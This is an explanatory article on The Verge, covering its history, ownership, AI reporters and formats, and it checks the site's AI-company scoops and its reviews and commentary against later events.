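# The Verge and its coverage of artificial intelligence

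## What is The Verge, and who covers AI there?

The Verge is an American technology news site based in New York. It publishes news, product reviews, features, newsletters and podcasts, mostly about consumer technology and the companies behind it. Those companies now include AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train large AI models. Vox Media launched the site in 2011. In June 2026 Penske Media Corporation, the publisher of Variety, Rolling Stone and Billboard, agreed to buy it.

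### Founding

Former staff of Engadget, a gadget blog owned by AOL, started The Verge without AOL's involvement. As many as nine of Engadget's writers, editors and product developers resigned in March and April 2011, including the editor-in-chief, Joshua Topolsky, and the managing editor, Nilay Patel. Topolsky had been in conflict with Michael Arrington of TechCrunch, another site AOL had bought, and someone had leaked an AOL training document that put profitability first in deciding what the company's blogs should publish.

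They took them to SB Nation, a network of sports blogs whose chief executive, Jim Bankoff, had led the purchase of Engadget when he worked at AOL in 2005. While building the new site, the group kept publishing on an interim one, This Is My Next, which had 3 million unique visitors a month by October. The Verge opened on 1 November 2011 with twelve former Engadget employees alongside Topolsky. At the same time, SB Nation and The Verge got a new parent company, Vox Media.

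Patel, who has a law degree, went to the sister site Vox.com in March 2014 as acting managing editor but returned within months. Poynter reported that he became The Verge's top editor when Topolsky left for Bloomberg that summer. He still held the post in September 2026, when Roush (2026) excerpted his remarks in *Why The Verge's Patel is ranting on his podcast* for the trade site Talking Biz News. Patel has been in charge since before OpenAI existed, so any settled attitude to AI companies in The Verge's commentary is probably his.

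### How it earns money

The Verge had no paywall for its first thirteen years and relied largely on advertising. That business weakened as Google's search engine sent publishers fewer readers. AdExchanger's *What Remains Of Vox Media Is Getting Bought By Penske Media Corp* (2026) listed layoffs at Vox Media in six months between December 2024 and January 2026, but did not break them down by site. In May 2026, Sean Keeley of the sports media site Awful Announcing wrote that The Verge remained relevant in technology and AI reporting but that its traffic had plummeted, though he gave no figures.

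In December 2024 The Verge began charging for some of its work, at first $7 a month or $50 a year. Subscribers get the premium reports, newsletters and reviews, see fewer ads, and since October 2025 have been able to hear The Vergecast, the site's main podcast, without ads. Patel later wrote that the site had met its subscriber goals for 2025 and that 85 percent of subscribers were choosing annual plans, according to Talking Biz News' *The Verge’s Cox is departing*. The high share of annual plans should make the income more stable, but the percentage doesn't show how many people are paying.

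In the autumn of 2026, Sara Guaglione of Digiday, a trade publication on digital media, reported that The Verge would require some readers to register before they could continue. Esther Cohen, The Verge's director of audience and subscriptions, told her that the test was for visitors from sources that bring a lot of traffic but few subscribers. The audience team had spent years on search rankings and viral posts, and now works on getting casual visitors to come to the site directly.

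### The 2026 sale

Investors valued Vox Media at about $1 billion in 2015. By 2023, when Penske invested $100 million and became the largest shareholder with a stake of about 20 percent, the valuation had fallen to around $500 million. The company was then sold in two parts. On 20 May 2026 it agreed to sell New York magazine, the news site Vox and the Vox Media Podcast Network to Lupa Systems, James Murdoch's investment firm. Axios' *Vox Media sells podcast biz, some publishing brands* (2026) valued that deal at around $300 million.

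The Verge was one of the remaining brands, along with Eater, SB Nation, Popsugar and The Dodo. Bankoff told staff that he had no plans to separate them, but Patel seems to have wanted a separate sale for The Verge. Roush's *The Verge’s Patel is seeking a buyer* (2026) cites a report by Oliver Darcy of the media newsletter Status that Patel was already meeting investors to find a buyer who would be a good steward of the site. It also cites an Adweek report that Jay Penske, the head of Penske Media, wanted all of the remaining brands or none.

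Penske's company announced on 18 June that it was buying all of them, at a price it did not disclose. It set up a subsidiary called PMX to hold the Vox Media brands and its own, more than 25 titles in total. Ryan Pauley, formerly president of Vox Media, runs PMX, and Vox Media's other shareholders keep a minority stake. The Verge thus moved from a parent that had a licensing deal with OpenAI to one that had sued Google over AI summaries.

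It is unclear whether the sale to Penske Media Corporation has formally closed. Penske used the word "Acquires" in the headline of its June announcement, but the text said it "has agreed to acquire" the brands, which normally means that the parties have a contract but have not yet completed the transfer. Knapp (2026), in *Penske Acquires Remaining Vox Media Brands One Month After Murdoch*, wrote for TheWrap that Penske "has acquired" them. The Hollywood Reporter, a Penske title, also treated the sale as complete. Penske does not appear to have announced a completion, as Lupa Systems did in July when its own purchase closed.

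Penske most likely owns The Verge now and operates it through PMX, but the date of the handover is unclear. As late as the autumn, Guaglione, probably out of habit, described the site as "Vox Media-owned" in a passage that Talking Biz News quoted. By then the Vox Media name belonged to Murdoch's new subsidiary, which never bought The Verge.

The ownership of The Verge's podcasts is harder to establish. The two relevant shows are The Vergecast and Decoder, on which Patel interviews executives and explains the news. In January 2026, Vox Media (2026) named both as part of its podcast network. In the May credits of The Verge's *Decoder with Nilay Patel*, the producers described the show as a production of The Verge and as part of that network. Murdoch's firm then bought the network, and Sounds Profitable's *The Podcast Discovery Playbook 2026* confirmed that Penske's deal did not include it.

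This seems to put both shows with Murdoch. But when Lupa Systems announced that its purchase was complete, it named nine podcasts, and neither Decoder nor The Vergecast was among them. Penske Media Corporation did not mention either show. When Kate Cox, Decoder's senior producer, left in the autumn, Talking Biz News described her as leaving The Verge. The Verge may make the shows while Murdoch's network distributes them and sells the advertising, which would fit all this, but neither buyer announced such terms. The arrangement matters financially because the network as a whole brought in more than $80 million in 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

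### The AI desk

James Vincent covered artificial intelligence and machine learning at The Verge before AI became a job title there. Formerly the online science and technology editor of The Independent, he was a senior reporter at The Verge until December 2023. Roush (2023), in *Vincent departing The Verge after eight years*, gave his time at the site as eight years in the headline and nine in the text, so he must have arrived in 2014 or 2015. Most of that time came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He had wide interests for a beat reporter, and his book, *Beyond Measure*, is a history of measurement. He left weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

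Kylie Robison joined The Verge as senior AI reporter on 6 May 2024. She came from Fortune, where she had written a cover story on OpenAI and regularly broke news about Twitter. Talking Biz News reported that she would lead the AI coverage, work closely with the policy and technology teams, and write about the people and companies shaping AI and how consumers and creators use it. She later moved to Wired as a senior correspondent, left in 2025, and by December of that year had joined Core Media, the journalist Ashlee Vance's science and technology outlet, as Roush noted in *Robison joins Vance’s Core Media* (2025).

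Hayden Field took the same title on 2 June 2025, after covering generative AI for CNBC. The Verge (2025) assigned her to lead coverage of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Apple, as well as their tools' effects on society and regulators' response. In an interview a few months later, excerpted by Talking Biz News, Field listed the industry's power dynamics and who is driving the technology among her main concerns. Robison and Field were both assigned to focus on companies and the people who run them, which is the kind of reporting that depends most on private sources. Hiring notices are promotional, though, so they are limited evidence.

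The Verge's AI coverage also depends on who holds the job. A scoop, meaning news that one outlet publishes before any other, often comes from unnamed sources who talk to a particular reporter. When that reporter leaves, the outlet tends to lose those sources too. Vincent, Robison and Field followed one another within eighteen months, so The Verge's AI coverage since 2023 is in large part the work of several individuals, some of whom now work for competitors.

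In September 2025 the site added Robert Hart to its AI desk (the reporters and editors whose main subject is AI). Hart, who is based in London, had led breaking news on science, technology and health from Forbes's London desk. His subjects include safety threats, AI policy, the use of AI in health and science, and AI labs. Roush reported in *Hart now covering AI for The Verge* (2025) that a senior fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supported his work.

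Field and Hart are the most recent AI appointments on record, and they are probably still the core of the desk in late 2026. The evidence is thin. Talking Biz News, which tracks journalists' job changes, ran several items about The Verge from late 2025 to autumn 2026. It reported Cox's departure but did not report either Field or Hart leaving.

Other staff cover AI as part of different beats. Tom Warren, a former editor-in-chief of the tech site Neowin who joined The Verge around the time it launched, writes Notepad, a weekly newsletter on Microsoft and its bets on AI, gaming and computing. Alex Heath wrote another newsletter, Command Line. By January 2026, Vox Media described him only as a journalist and co-host, with brand strategist Ellis Hamburger, of the podcast ACCESS, while it still introduced Patel as The Verge's editor-in-chief.

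The policy reporters cover Congress, regulators and the courts, so they write about AI whenever it becomes a legal question. Russell Brandom was policy editor from September 2018 until he left at the end of 2022 (Roush, *Policy editor Brandom departs The Verge*, 2022). Lauren Feiner was senior policy reporter by April 2024, when she appeared on Decoder to explain the new law against TikTok and, as background, the lack of a federal privacy law. Before producing Decoder, Cox had also worked in policy journalism, editing policy coverage at Protocol and reporting on technology policy for Ars Technica.

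### What each format does

The Verge can cover the same AI product in several forms, which carry different weight. Ordinary news stories report an event or announcement. Since a redesign in September 2022, the home page has also worked as a running feed where staff post short items pointing to social media or other publications' reporting, partly to reduce rewriting of other outlets' stories. William Joel, the executive creative director, has since separated the stories and the feed more clearly and described the site as "part magazine, part firehose of news". A feed item may contain no reporting by The Verge, so readers may want to check where its facts come from.

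Each newsletter has its own writer. The Verge promises scoops, interviews and analysis in Warren's Notepad, but only subscribers can read it, so most people will learn of his findings secondhand. David Pierce's Installer is more like a friend's recommendations than reporting, with a weekly list of things to download, watch, read and listen to.

Product reviews have been The Verge's specialty from the start, as they were for its founders at Engadget, and the site has also published a buying guide since 2014. A review can show whether, on the day of the test, an AI assistant did what its maker advertised. It is a poor guide to how the underlying model works or how the company behaves. The reviewers are separate from the AI desk.

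Decoder began in 2020 as a programme of long interviews, mainly with chief executives and policymakers. In February 2024 Patel added a second weekly episode, on Thursdays, in which he discusses a subject in the news with Verge reporters and outside experts. The site publishes transcripts of the interviews, so readers can check what an executive said about AI. Patel has also used the show for opinion monologues, which he calls essays and would once have written as a column.

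In remarks that Roush excerpted in *The Verge’s Patel talks about journalism’s role* (2026), Patel said that his show refuses brand deals and integrated sponsorships, and that guests have to appear on its terms. The Verge has also enforced its staff's independence from the companies it covers. In September 2016, it fired its deputy editor, Chris Ziegler, one of the original Engadget group, after learning that he had been working for Apple since July.

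The Vergecast is a looser show in which Verge staff talk through the news, with Pierce as host and Patel as a regular co-host. Its first episode came out three days after the site opened. The show was weekly for years, went to two episodes a week in early 2024, and has come out every weekday since 1 June 2026. At that pace, the hosts may well discuss an AI product before any reviewer has had time to use it.

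## How well has its reporting on AI companies held up?

Most of The Verge's scoops about AI labs depend on unnamed sources. Readers can't question these sources, but they can learn a little from how The Verge describes them. "Multiple people familiar with the matter" are better than one person if they learned the news independently. "A source close to Altman" is more useful because readers can guess which side of a dispute the source is on, though neither description explains how the source got the information.

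Later events are not always a reliable test of a scoop's accuracy. A company may change its plans after a reporter has described them accurately, or issue a denial that doesn't dispute most of the report. The scoops that other outlets followed up are also the easiest to check, and they may not be typical of what The Verge publishes.

### The weekend after Altman's firing

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. The next day, in The Verge's *OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO* (2023), Alex Heath and Nilay Patel cited multiple people familiar with the matter. One of them described Altman as "ambivalent" about returning and likely to want changes in how the company was run. Kaur (2023) relayed the news for Reuters under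 the same headline, in a single sentence that credited The Verge.

The Verge then added a stronger claim from one source "close to Altman", who said the board had agreed in principle to resign and to bring back Altman and Greg Brockman, the president who had quit hours after the firing. According to the source, the directors had since wavered and missed a 5pm deadline by which many employees were ready to resign. OpenAI didn't answer The Verge's request for comment, and Microsoft, its largest investor, declined to comment.

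The talks did take place. Oreskovic (2023) collected other outlets' findings for Fortune in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*. On Saturday night, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff in a memo that the company was optimistic about getting both men back. On Sunday, the two were at its headquarters while Murati and other executives pressed the board to reinstate them.

It is harder to judge whether the board had agreed to resign. In *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse*, Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported for Bloomberg that the directors had agreed in principle to step down and then refused to do so officially. That matches The Verge's version, but Bloomberg may have relied on sources on the same side of the dispute, and no director seems to have confirmed it publicly.

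Oreskovic could not establish whether anyone resigned as threatened when the deadline passed. The Verge was careful to warn in its running updates that Altman's return was "still not a done deal". By Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, so the source was probably right that the threat was serious, even if Saturday's deadline meant little.

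A second deadline passed on Sunday, and that night The Verge reported that the deal had collapsed and that Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch, was taking over. Two days later OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return, with a new initial board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. SiliconANGLE's *It's over* (2023) cited a Verge source who said this board's only purpose was to choose a larger one. The source close to Altman had been nearly right in describing the resignation of all four directors who fired him, since only D'Angelo kept his seat.

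The Verge had much less information from the directors. Its Saturday story identified nobody as speaking for them. It said nothing about their reasons except that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had been instrumental in the firing, and that his role suggested a power struggle between OpenAI's research and product staff. It also called the firing a "coup" and described the company as in free fall without Altman, which is probably how his supporters saw it.

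The directors have since given a different account. Helen Toner, one of the four, said on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund. In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had for at least a year considered proposing Altman's removal, and that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. He accused Altman in the memo of a consistent pattern of lying, and testified that most of the screenshots he used as evidence came from Murati.

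Toner and Sutskever both have reason to justify their votes, but Sutskever was under oath, and both attributed the firing to concerns about Altman's honesty. The board's short announcement on the Friday had given the same reason. None of The Verge's sources that weekend explained the basis for it or mentioned that Murati, who was pressing for Altman's return, had supplied evidence against him.

### The Q* letter

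The day after the agreement on Altman's return, Reuters offered another explanation for his firing. *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said several staff researchers had written to the board warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery involved Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), an OpenAI project that could solve simple mathematical problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers did not respond to its questions. The sources said the letter was one of several grievances behind the firing.

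Heath, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported instead that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that research progress had played no part in the firing. The technology blog Pixel Envy compared the two accounts in *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* and pointed out that Reuters had two sources to Heath's one. It also noted that either account could be true without OpenAI having made a real breakthrough.

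A week later, two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger that the directors had received no letter and that it wasn't clear anyone had written one, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023). That could make three sources against two, but one of The Messenger's may also have been Heath's source, and readers can't tell because the sources are anonymous.

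Both accounts could be partly right. Researchers may have written a letter that never reached the directors, or raised their concerns in some other way. An OpenAI spokesperson said the researchers' concerns did not prompt the board's actions, but did not deny that they had concerns.

Later evidence favours Heath's source on the cause of the firing, since Toner and Sutskever both blamed Altman's conduct. The denial about the letter is plausible but unproven. Nobody seems to have published a copy, and someone who knows what most directors received may not know what one of them received.

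### Orion

On 24 October 2024 Kylie Robison reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI planned to release its next major model, Orion, by December. Trusted partners would see it before it reached ChatGPT, and Microsoft expected access as early as November. Altman replied on X with "fake news out of control" and complained that the media would print "random fantasy", according to *OpenAI confirms its potential GPT-4 successor won't launch this year* (2024) on the AI news site The Decoder (no relation to Patel's podcast).

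An OpenAI spokesperson gave TechCrunch a more precise statement, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Says It Won't Release a Model Called Orion This Year*: "We don't have plans to release a model code-named Orion this year." That ruled out the date but left open whether Orion existed and whether OpenAI had once meant to release it in December.

Orion did exist. In February 2025, Altman wrote that GPT-4.5 was the model OpenAI had called Orion internally, according to Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5*. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February as a research preview for developers and ChatGPT Pro subscribers, according to its *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025).

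The Verge was right about the name and that the model would succeed GPT-4, but wrong about the date by about two months. The order of release also differed from its report, since some ChatGPT customers got the model on the first day, although partners may have had private previews before then.

It is less clear whether the December date was an error or an abandoned plan. Nolan mentioned several reports from late 2024 that OpenAI's new model was behind schedule and over budget. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that, according to two former employees, OpenAI had originally intended Orion to be GPT-5, but it never improved enough on GPT-4. With those problems, OpenAI could easily have set a December target and missed it.

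But OpenAI denied having such a plan within about a day of the story. If the denial was honest, either Robison's sources were wrong or OpenAI had dropped the date before The Verge published it. Altman's "random fantasy" was still a poor description of a report about a real model, which his company released four months later.

### Tom Warren's release dates

Microsoft has run OpenAI's models on its servers and built them into its own products, so its staff often need to prepare before a release. This is probably why Tom Warren, whose newsletter Notepad is mainly about Microsoft, has been able to predict OpenAI's releases. His dates are therefore likely to be the targets Microsoft is working towards, which OpenAI can change.

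The Verge reported that OpenAI would release an open-weight model, meaning one whose numerical parameters anyone can download, the following week, but OpenAI delayed it almost immediately, in July 2025. The Verge expected the model to have abilities similar to those of o3-mini, an existing OpenAI reasoning model, and to be available through Microsoft's Azure and other providers, according to The Decoder (2025). Altman confirmed the planned date when he announced the delay. "We planned to launch our open-weight model next week," he wrote in a post quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*, adding that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests.

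The Verge reported the plan correctly, and OpenAI changed it after publication. A new target of the end of July also slipped, but only by a few days. OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August, according to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025).

Warren's forecast for GPT-5 was more accurate. According to The Decoder's *Reports say GPT-5 could arrive in August with improvements in coding*, he wrote that OpenAI was preparing to launch it in early August in standard, "mini" and "nano" versions, with the nano available only to developers. OpenAI released GPT-5 in those versions on 7 August, and Microsoft (2025) told customers the same day that the model was starting to appear in its Copilot assistant.

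The new information in Warren's forecast was the date and the three versions of GPT-5, and he got both right. He also reported that GPT-5 would combine OpenAI's ordinary and reasoning models, but Altman had already announced that in February, so it didn't test Warren's sources.

These few cases suggest that Warren is more reliable about what OpenAI is about to release than about the exact date. His full record may be better or worse. Other outlets are more likely to repeat a forecast about GPT-5 than one about a minor Microsoft update, so some of his misses may have gone unnoticed behind the paywall.

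### Windsurf

Hayden Field's scoop on Windsurf, a startup that made an AI coding tool, is the easiest of these to confirm. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for $3 billion. On 11 July, The Verge reported that the deal was off. Business Insider credited The Verge with the news and published a statement from a Google spokesperson welcoming some of Windsurf's staff to Google DeepMind. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and his co-founder, Douglas Chen, also confirmed on the record that they were leaving.

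Nusca (2025) reported the collapse in Fortune's newsletter the following Monday. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and that Cognition, another AI coding company, bought what was left.

Field's story was less likely to be wrong than Robison's on Orion, because she was reporting something that had already happened and the people involved soon had to announce where they were going. Her scoop is also consistent with Bloomberg's May report, since OpenAI and Windsurf had a tentative deal and failed to complete it.

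### The Pentagon contract

Field's most contentious story came in early March 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that can kill without human oversight, and the government had moved to blacklist the company. On 27 February, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached an agreement with the Pentagon, with safety limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026).

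Field disputed this in *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance*. A source familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations with AI companies told her that OpenAI's terms were much softer than the ones Anthropic had wanted, because they allowed "any lawful use". The source also said the Pentagon had refused to give up collecting and analysing bulk data on Americans.

Much surveillance is lawful. Government agencies may buy people's data from brokers, and an AI system could combine those purchases into detailed profiles of millions of people. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that this could amount to mass surveillance without breaking any law.

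OpenAI rejected Field's account. Its spokesperson, Kate Waters, told her that the Pentagon had not asked for such powers and that the agreement did not allow "bulk, open-ended, or generalized" collection or analysis of Americans' data. Field printed the reply and asked Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, about it. Shoker thought the adjectives left room for less general surveillance.

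Much of Field's argument didn't depend on anonymous sources, because OpenAI had published excerpts from the contract and several of the critics she quoted gave their names. Others also found the gap. By 1 March, Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) had reported critics' warnings that the terms covered private information but not public data.

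OpenAI soon changed the wording. In a 2 March update to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company said it had added a ban on domestic surveillance that explicitly covered commercially acquired personal data. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the earlier text would have allowed the Pentagon to use location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. Altman told employees that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the announcement and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, went further and accepted, in a comment quoted by TechRadar, that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered".

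This is strong evidence that Field was right about the gap in the original contract. Her article describes that version, so the amendment made its account of surveillance outdated but not wrong.

The amendment is weak evidence of what the Pentagon had demanded in private. Waters denied that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for bulk surveillance, and a Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If Field's source was right that the Pentagon wouldn't back down, it is odd that it accepted the new clause within days. Public criticism may have changed its position, or it may have thought the clause would barely restrict it, since the ban covers only intentional surveillance.

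The source's interests are also unclear. Someone familiar with the Pentagon's talks with several AI companies could work for the government, for OpenAI or for one of its competitors. "Caved" is The Verge's judgement. It implies that OpenAI gave up protections it had really tried to get, which is hard to establish without a fuller account of the talks.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called the amended terms a significant improvement on surveillance but pointed out that they didn't address autonomous weapons, according to Fortune (2026). Field's criticism of the weapons terms therefore still applies. The excerpts barred OpenAI's technology from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control.

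OpenAI insists that its models cannot power autonomous weapons, partly because it will run them only in the cloud and not on devices such as drones. Field's source answered that most of the decisions leading up to a strike involve cloud computing. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that the contract's references to existing law leave much of the interpretation to the Pentagon, and that the public can't assess how the limits work without seeing the full agreement.

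## What does The Verge say about AI, and has it been right?

The Verge's reviews and commentary depend much less on unnamed sources than its scoops do, so readers can check them more easily. Its sceptical coverage of AI contains three kinds of claim that are easy to confuse: that a product doesn't work, that people don't want what AI companies offer, and that the technology can't do what its makers promise. A reviewer can show that a product doesn't work by using it for a couple of weeks. Showing that people don't want AI requires evidence about what they do with it and why they dislike it. Predictions about what the technology can never do are the riskiest, because a single result can refute them.

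### The Humane AI Pin

The AI Pin was a small computer that clipped to the wearer's clothes and was meant to replace some uses of a phone. It had a voice assistant, a camera and a projector that displayed text on the wearer's palm. Humane, a startup whose founders came from Apple, charged $699 for it plus $24 a month. David Pierce reviewed it for The Verge in April 2024. Boing Boing's *Scathing reviews of AI Pin that's supposed to replace your cellphone* (2024) quoted his review: "The AI Pin doesn't work. I don't know how else to say it."

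Pierce wore the Pin for just under two weeks. The technology writer Siegler quoted his results at length in *Most of the time, nothing happens*. About half of Pierce's calls never went out, and about half of his incoming calls went to voicemail without ringing. The Pin couldn't set a timer or add anything to a calendar. It correctly identified "the thing with the presidents in South Dakota" as Mount Rushmore, but misidentified the Brooklyn Bridge as the Triborough Bridge. He counted three or four failures for every success. The Pin often overheated, and once it and its spare battery went flat in five hours while sitting in his backpack.

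These are one person's rough estimates, but other reviewers had similar trouble. According to TechRadar's *Humane AI Pin review roundup*, the YouTube reviewer Marques Brownlee called the Pin the worst product he had ever reviewed, and CNET advised readers not to consider buying it. Most reviewers complained about slow answers. They disagreed about the battery, which CNET thought was decent, and about whether the idea had a future. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman thought that controlling a device by voice and a projector would never work. Pierce was more hopeful. He found that he did many things on his phone that he would rather do elsewhere, and he ended by calling the Pin "an exciting idea and an infuriating product", in a passage quoted in OSnews' *Humane AI Pins review confirm what we already expected it's useless trash*.

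Harsh reviews can hurt a young company that needs sales to pay for improvements. Humane had promised to add timers to the Pin in a software update that summer. Ken Kocienda, its head of product engineering, complained that social media rewarded hot takes and encouraged people to join in the scepticism. Siegler disliked criticising a startup, since the odds are already against it, but thought Humane had invited the scrutiny by promoting the Pin so heavily before it went on sale.

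A stronger reply is that Humane was charging full price. Pierce was advising people who were deciding whether to spend $699 that month, and they couldn't yet use a timer planned for the summer. He also kept his verdict on the Pin separate from his opinion of AI gadgets in general.

Humane stopped selling the Pin in February 2025, when HP agreed to buy much of its technology for $116 million. At the end of that month, Humane shut down the servers that handled the Pin's requests, so most features stopped working. Anyone who had followed Pierce's advice saved their money. The failure doesn't show that Humane couldn't have fixed the Pin, and the reviews may have made it harder to raise the money to try.

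### A favourable review

The Verge has also praised an AI assistant that was far from finished. In *Gemini task automation is slow, clunky, and super impressive*, senior reviewer Allison Johnson used a Pixel 10 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra to test a feature that lets Google's Gemini operate other apps on a phone. Gemini took nine minutes to order her dinner, which most people could do faster themselves, but she thought it still felt like the future.

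Both reviewers complained about speed, but Gemini did order the dinner, while the Pin often made Pierce wait and then failed. The reviews suggest that The Verge's reviewers will forgive a slow assistant if it completes the task, though two reviews are too few to establish how the site treats AI products in general.

### Software brain

Nilay Patel's best-known argument about AI concerns what people want. He made it in *The People Do Not Yearn for Automation*, published as an essay and a Decoder episode in April 2026. He began with polls. In one by NBC News, AI had a lower favourability rating than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, although nearly two-thirds of respondents had used ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot in the previous month. Quinnipiac found that more than 80 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35 percent were excited. Gallup found that 18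 percent of Gen Z felt hopeful about AI, down from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share who felt angry had risen from 22 to 31 percent.

Patel next argues that the industry can't solve this with marketing. Sam Altman had said AI needed better marketing, but ChatGPT already had 900 million weekly users, and people had seen Google's AI summaries and plenty of AI-generated junk in their feeds. "You can't advertise people out of reacting to their own experiences," Patel said.

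Patel then described "software brain", the outlook that he thinks keeps the industry from understanding this. Someone with software brain sees the world as a set of databases that code can control. Uber, for example, is a database of cars and riders. He accepts that this is a powerful way to run a business, because much of a modern company already consists of repeatedly collecting, analysing and acting on data. He expects AI to automate a lot of that work.

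He argued that outside business, the databases often don't match reality. Elon Musk's DOGE took control of government databases and then found that they didn't describe the government very well. Law depends on formal language and precedent, which makes it look like code, but nobody can feed in the facts of a case and reliably predict the result, because lawyers can always argue the other side.

The last premise is that AI assistants become more useful as people give them more of their email, calendars, files and messages. That requires people to make their lives readable to software, and Patel thinks computers should adapt to people instead. He concluded that people hate AI because "it flattens them", and that most don't want to automate their lives. As evidence he pointed to smart homes, which Apple, Google and Amazon have tried for more than a decade to make popular, without success.

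The polls are good evidence that AI is unpopular, but Patel didn't cite any that asked people whether they felt flattened. People may be worried about their jobs, electricity use or the power of technology companies, all of which he mentioned. The Quinnipiac figures also show mixed feelings. If more than 80 percent were concerned and 35 percent were excited, at least 15 percent were both.

People's use of AI is a more serious difficulty for him. Manton Reece, who develops the blogging service Micro.blog, agreed in *Software brain* that AI was causing a rift in society but pointed out that nearly a billion people used ChatGPT every week. He blamed much of the hostility to AI on distrust of AI companies, and thought developers could still build AI into software in helpful ways without forcing it on anyone.

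Patel can answer that people dislike AI because they have used it. That argument is more convincing for Google's AI summaries, which appear whether or not anyone asked for them, than for ChatGPT, which people usually have to choose to open. Some use ChatGPT because an employer expects them to, but many weekly users are probably getting something they want. The polls and the usage figures make more sense together if people like AI's help with particular tasks but distrust the companies and don't want AI in everything.

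Most of the published replies were favourable. Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, called the essay "terrific" and argued that smartphones and the web had met with curiosity, not a mainstream backlash. He gave no polls from those years. The programmer Willison (2026) called it "a superb piece of commentary" in *The people do not yearn for automation*. Their agreement shows that the essay persuaded some people who know software well, but it is little evidence of what the wider public Patel was describing thinks.

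### Questioning executives on Decoder

Patel draws some of the material for his essays from his interviews. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, came on Decoder to promote a fully automated arbitration system. She argued that people would accept a worse outcome as fairer if they felt the system had heard them. In the April essay Patel called this "pure software brain", though he admitted he didn't know whether her argument was right.

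Patel can also give executives a lot of room to talk. In February 2023 he interviewed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on the day Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Patel opened by summarising the launch and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, then asked him to "tell us what's going on". According to Business Insider, Nadella said he hoped Google would respond and "show that they can dance", and that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance.

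The remark was good publicity for Bing, and Bove (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*, repeated it in a headline three days later. Eight months later, Nadella testified at Google's antitrust trial about how hard it was to escape Google's power in search, and Oreskovic (2023), in *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance*, contrasted the testimony with the boast. The two statements are compatible, since Microsoft could have forced Google to respond without winning many of its users. Nadella also had a reason to emphasise Google's power in court, where a ruling against Google could help Bing.

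In March 2026, Patel interviewed Shishir Mehrotra, whose company had used AI to imitate Patel. Mehrotra runs Superhuman, formerly called Grammarly. In August 2025, its writing assistant introduced a feature called Expert Review, which offered writing suggestions from AI imitations of "experts". Reporters discovered that Patel was one of them. According to The Verge's *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me* (2026), nobody had asked the people imitated for permission.

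Patel and Mehrotra had arranged the interview about a month earlier to discuss AI and software more broadly, and Patel credited Mehrotra for not cancelling. Patel asked him about the difference between attributing an idea to someone and impersonating them, and what AI companies owe the people whose work they use. Patel knew the subject well and had good reason to press for answers, but he was also one of the injured parties. The title makes that obvious, so listeners can take it into account.

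### The Vergecast on smart glasses

The Vergecast's hosts often base their arguments on what a product needs to work. In July 2026, Patel said that augmented reality glasses, which lay information over what the wearer sees, need a camera that records continuously. He argued that no chip small enough for the frame could process the video in real time without using too much power, so the glasses would have to send it to a company's servers. He concluded that companies would have to invade people's privacy to make the product, and said "maybe you shouldn't" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

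The point about chips could become outdated within a few years, but part of the privacy objection would remain. If glasses could process video themselves, less of it would have to leave the device, though they would still need a camera pointed at everyone nearby.

On The Vergecast in November, Patel explained AI's unpopularity differently from how he had in his April essay. He said the products weren't good enough to justify their downsides, including noisy data centres, and that the industry would have to make better ones. If better products would win people over, they must object to automation less than he suggested in the essay.

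### Can a language model think?

The Verge's most ambitious claim about the limits of AI came from an outside contributor. Benjamin Riley, founder of the consultancy Cognitive Resonance, made it in "Large Language Mistake", an essay published in November 2025. The essay was widely read and was discussed at length on Slashdot under the title "AI Can't Think".

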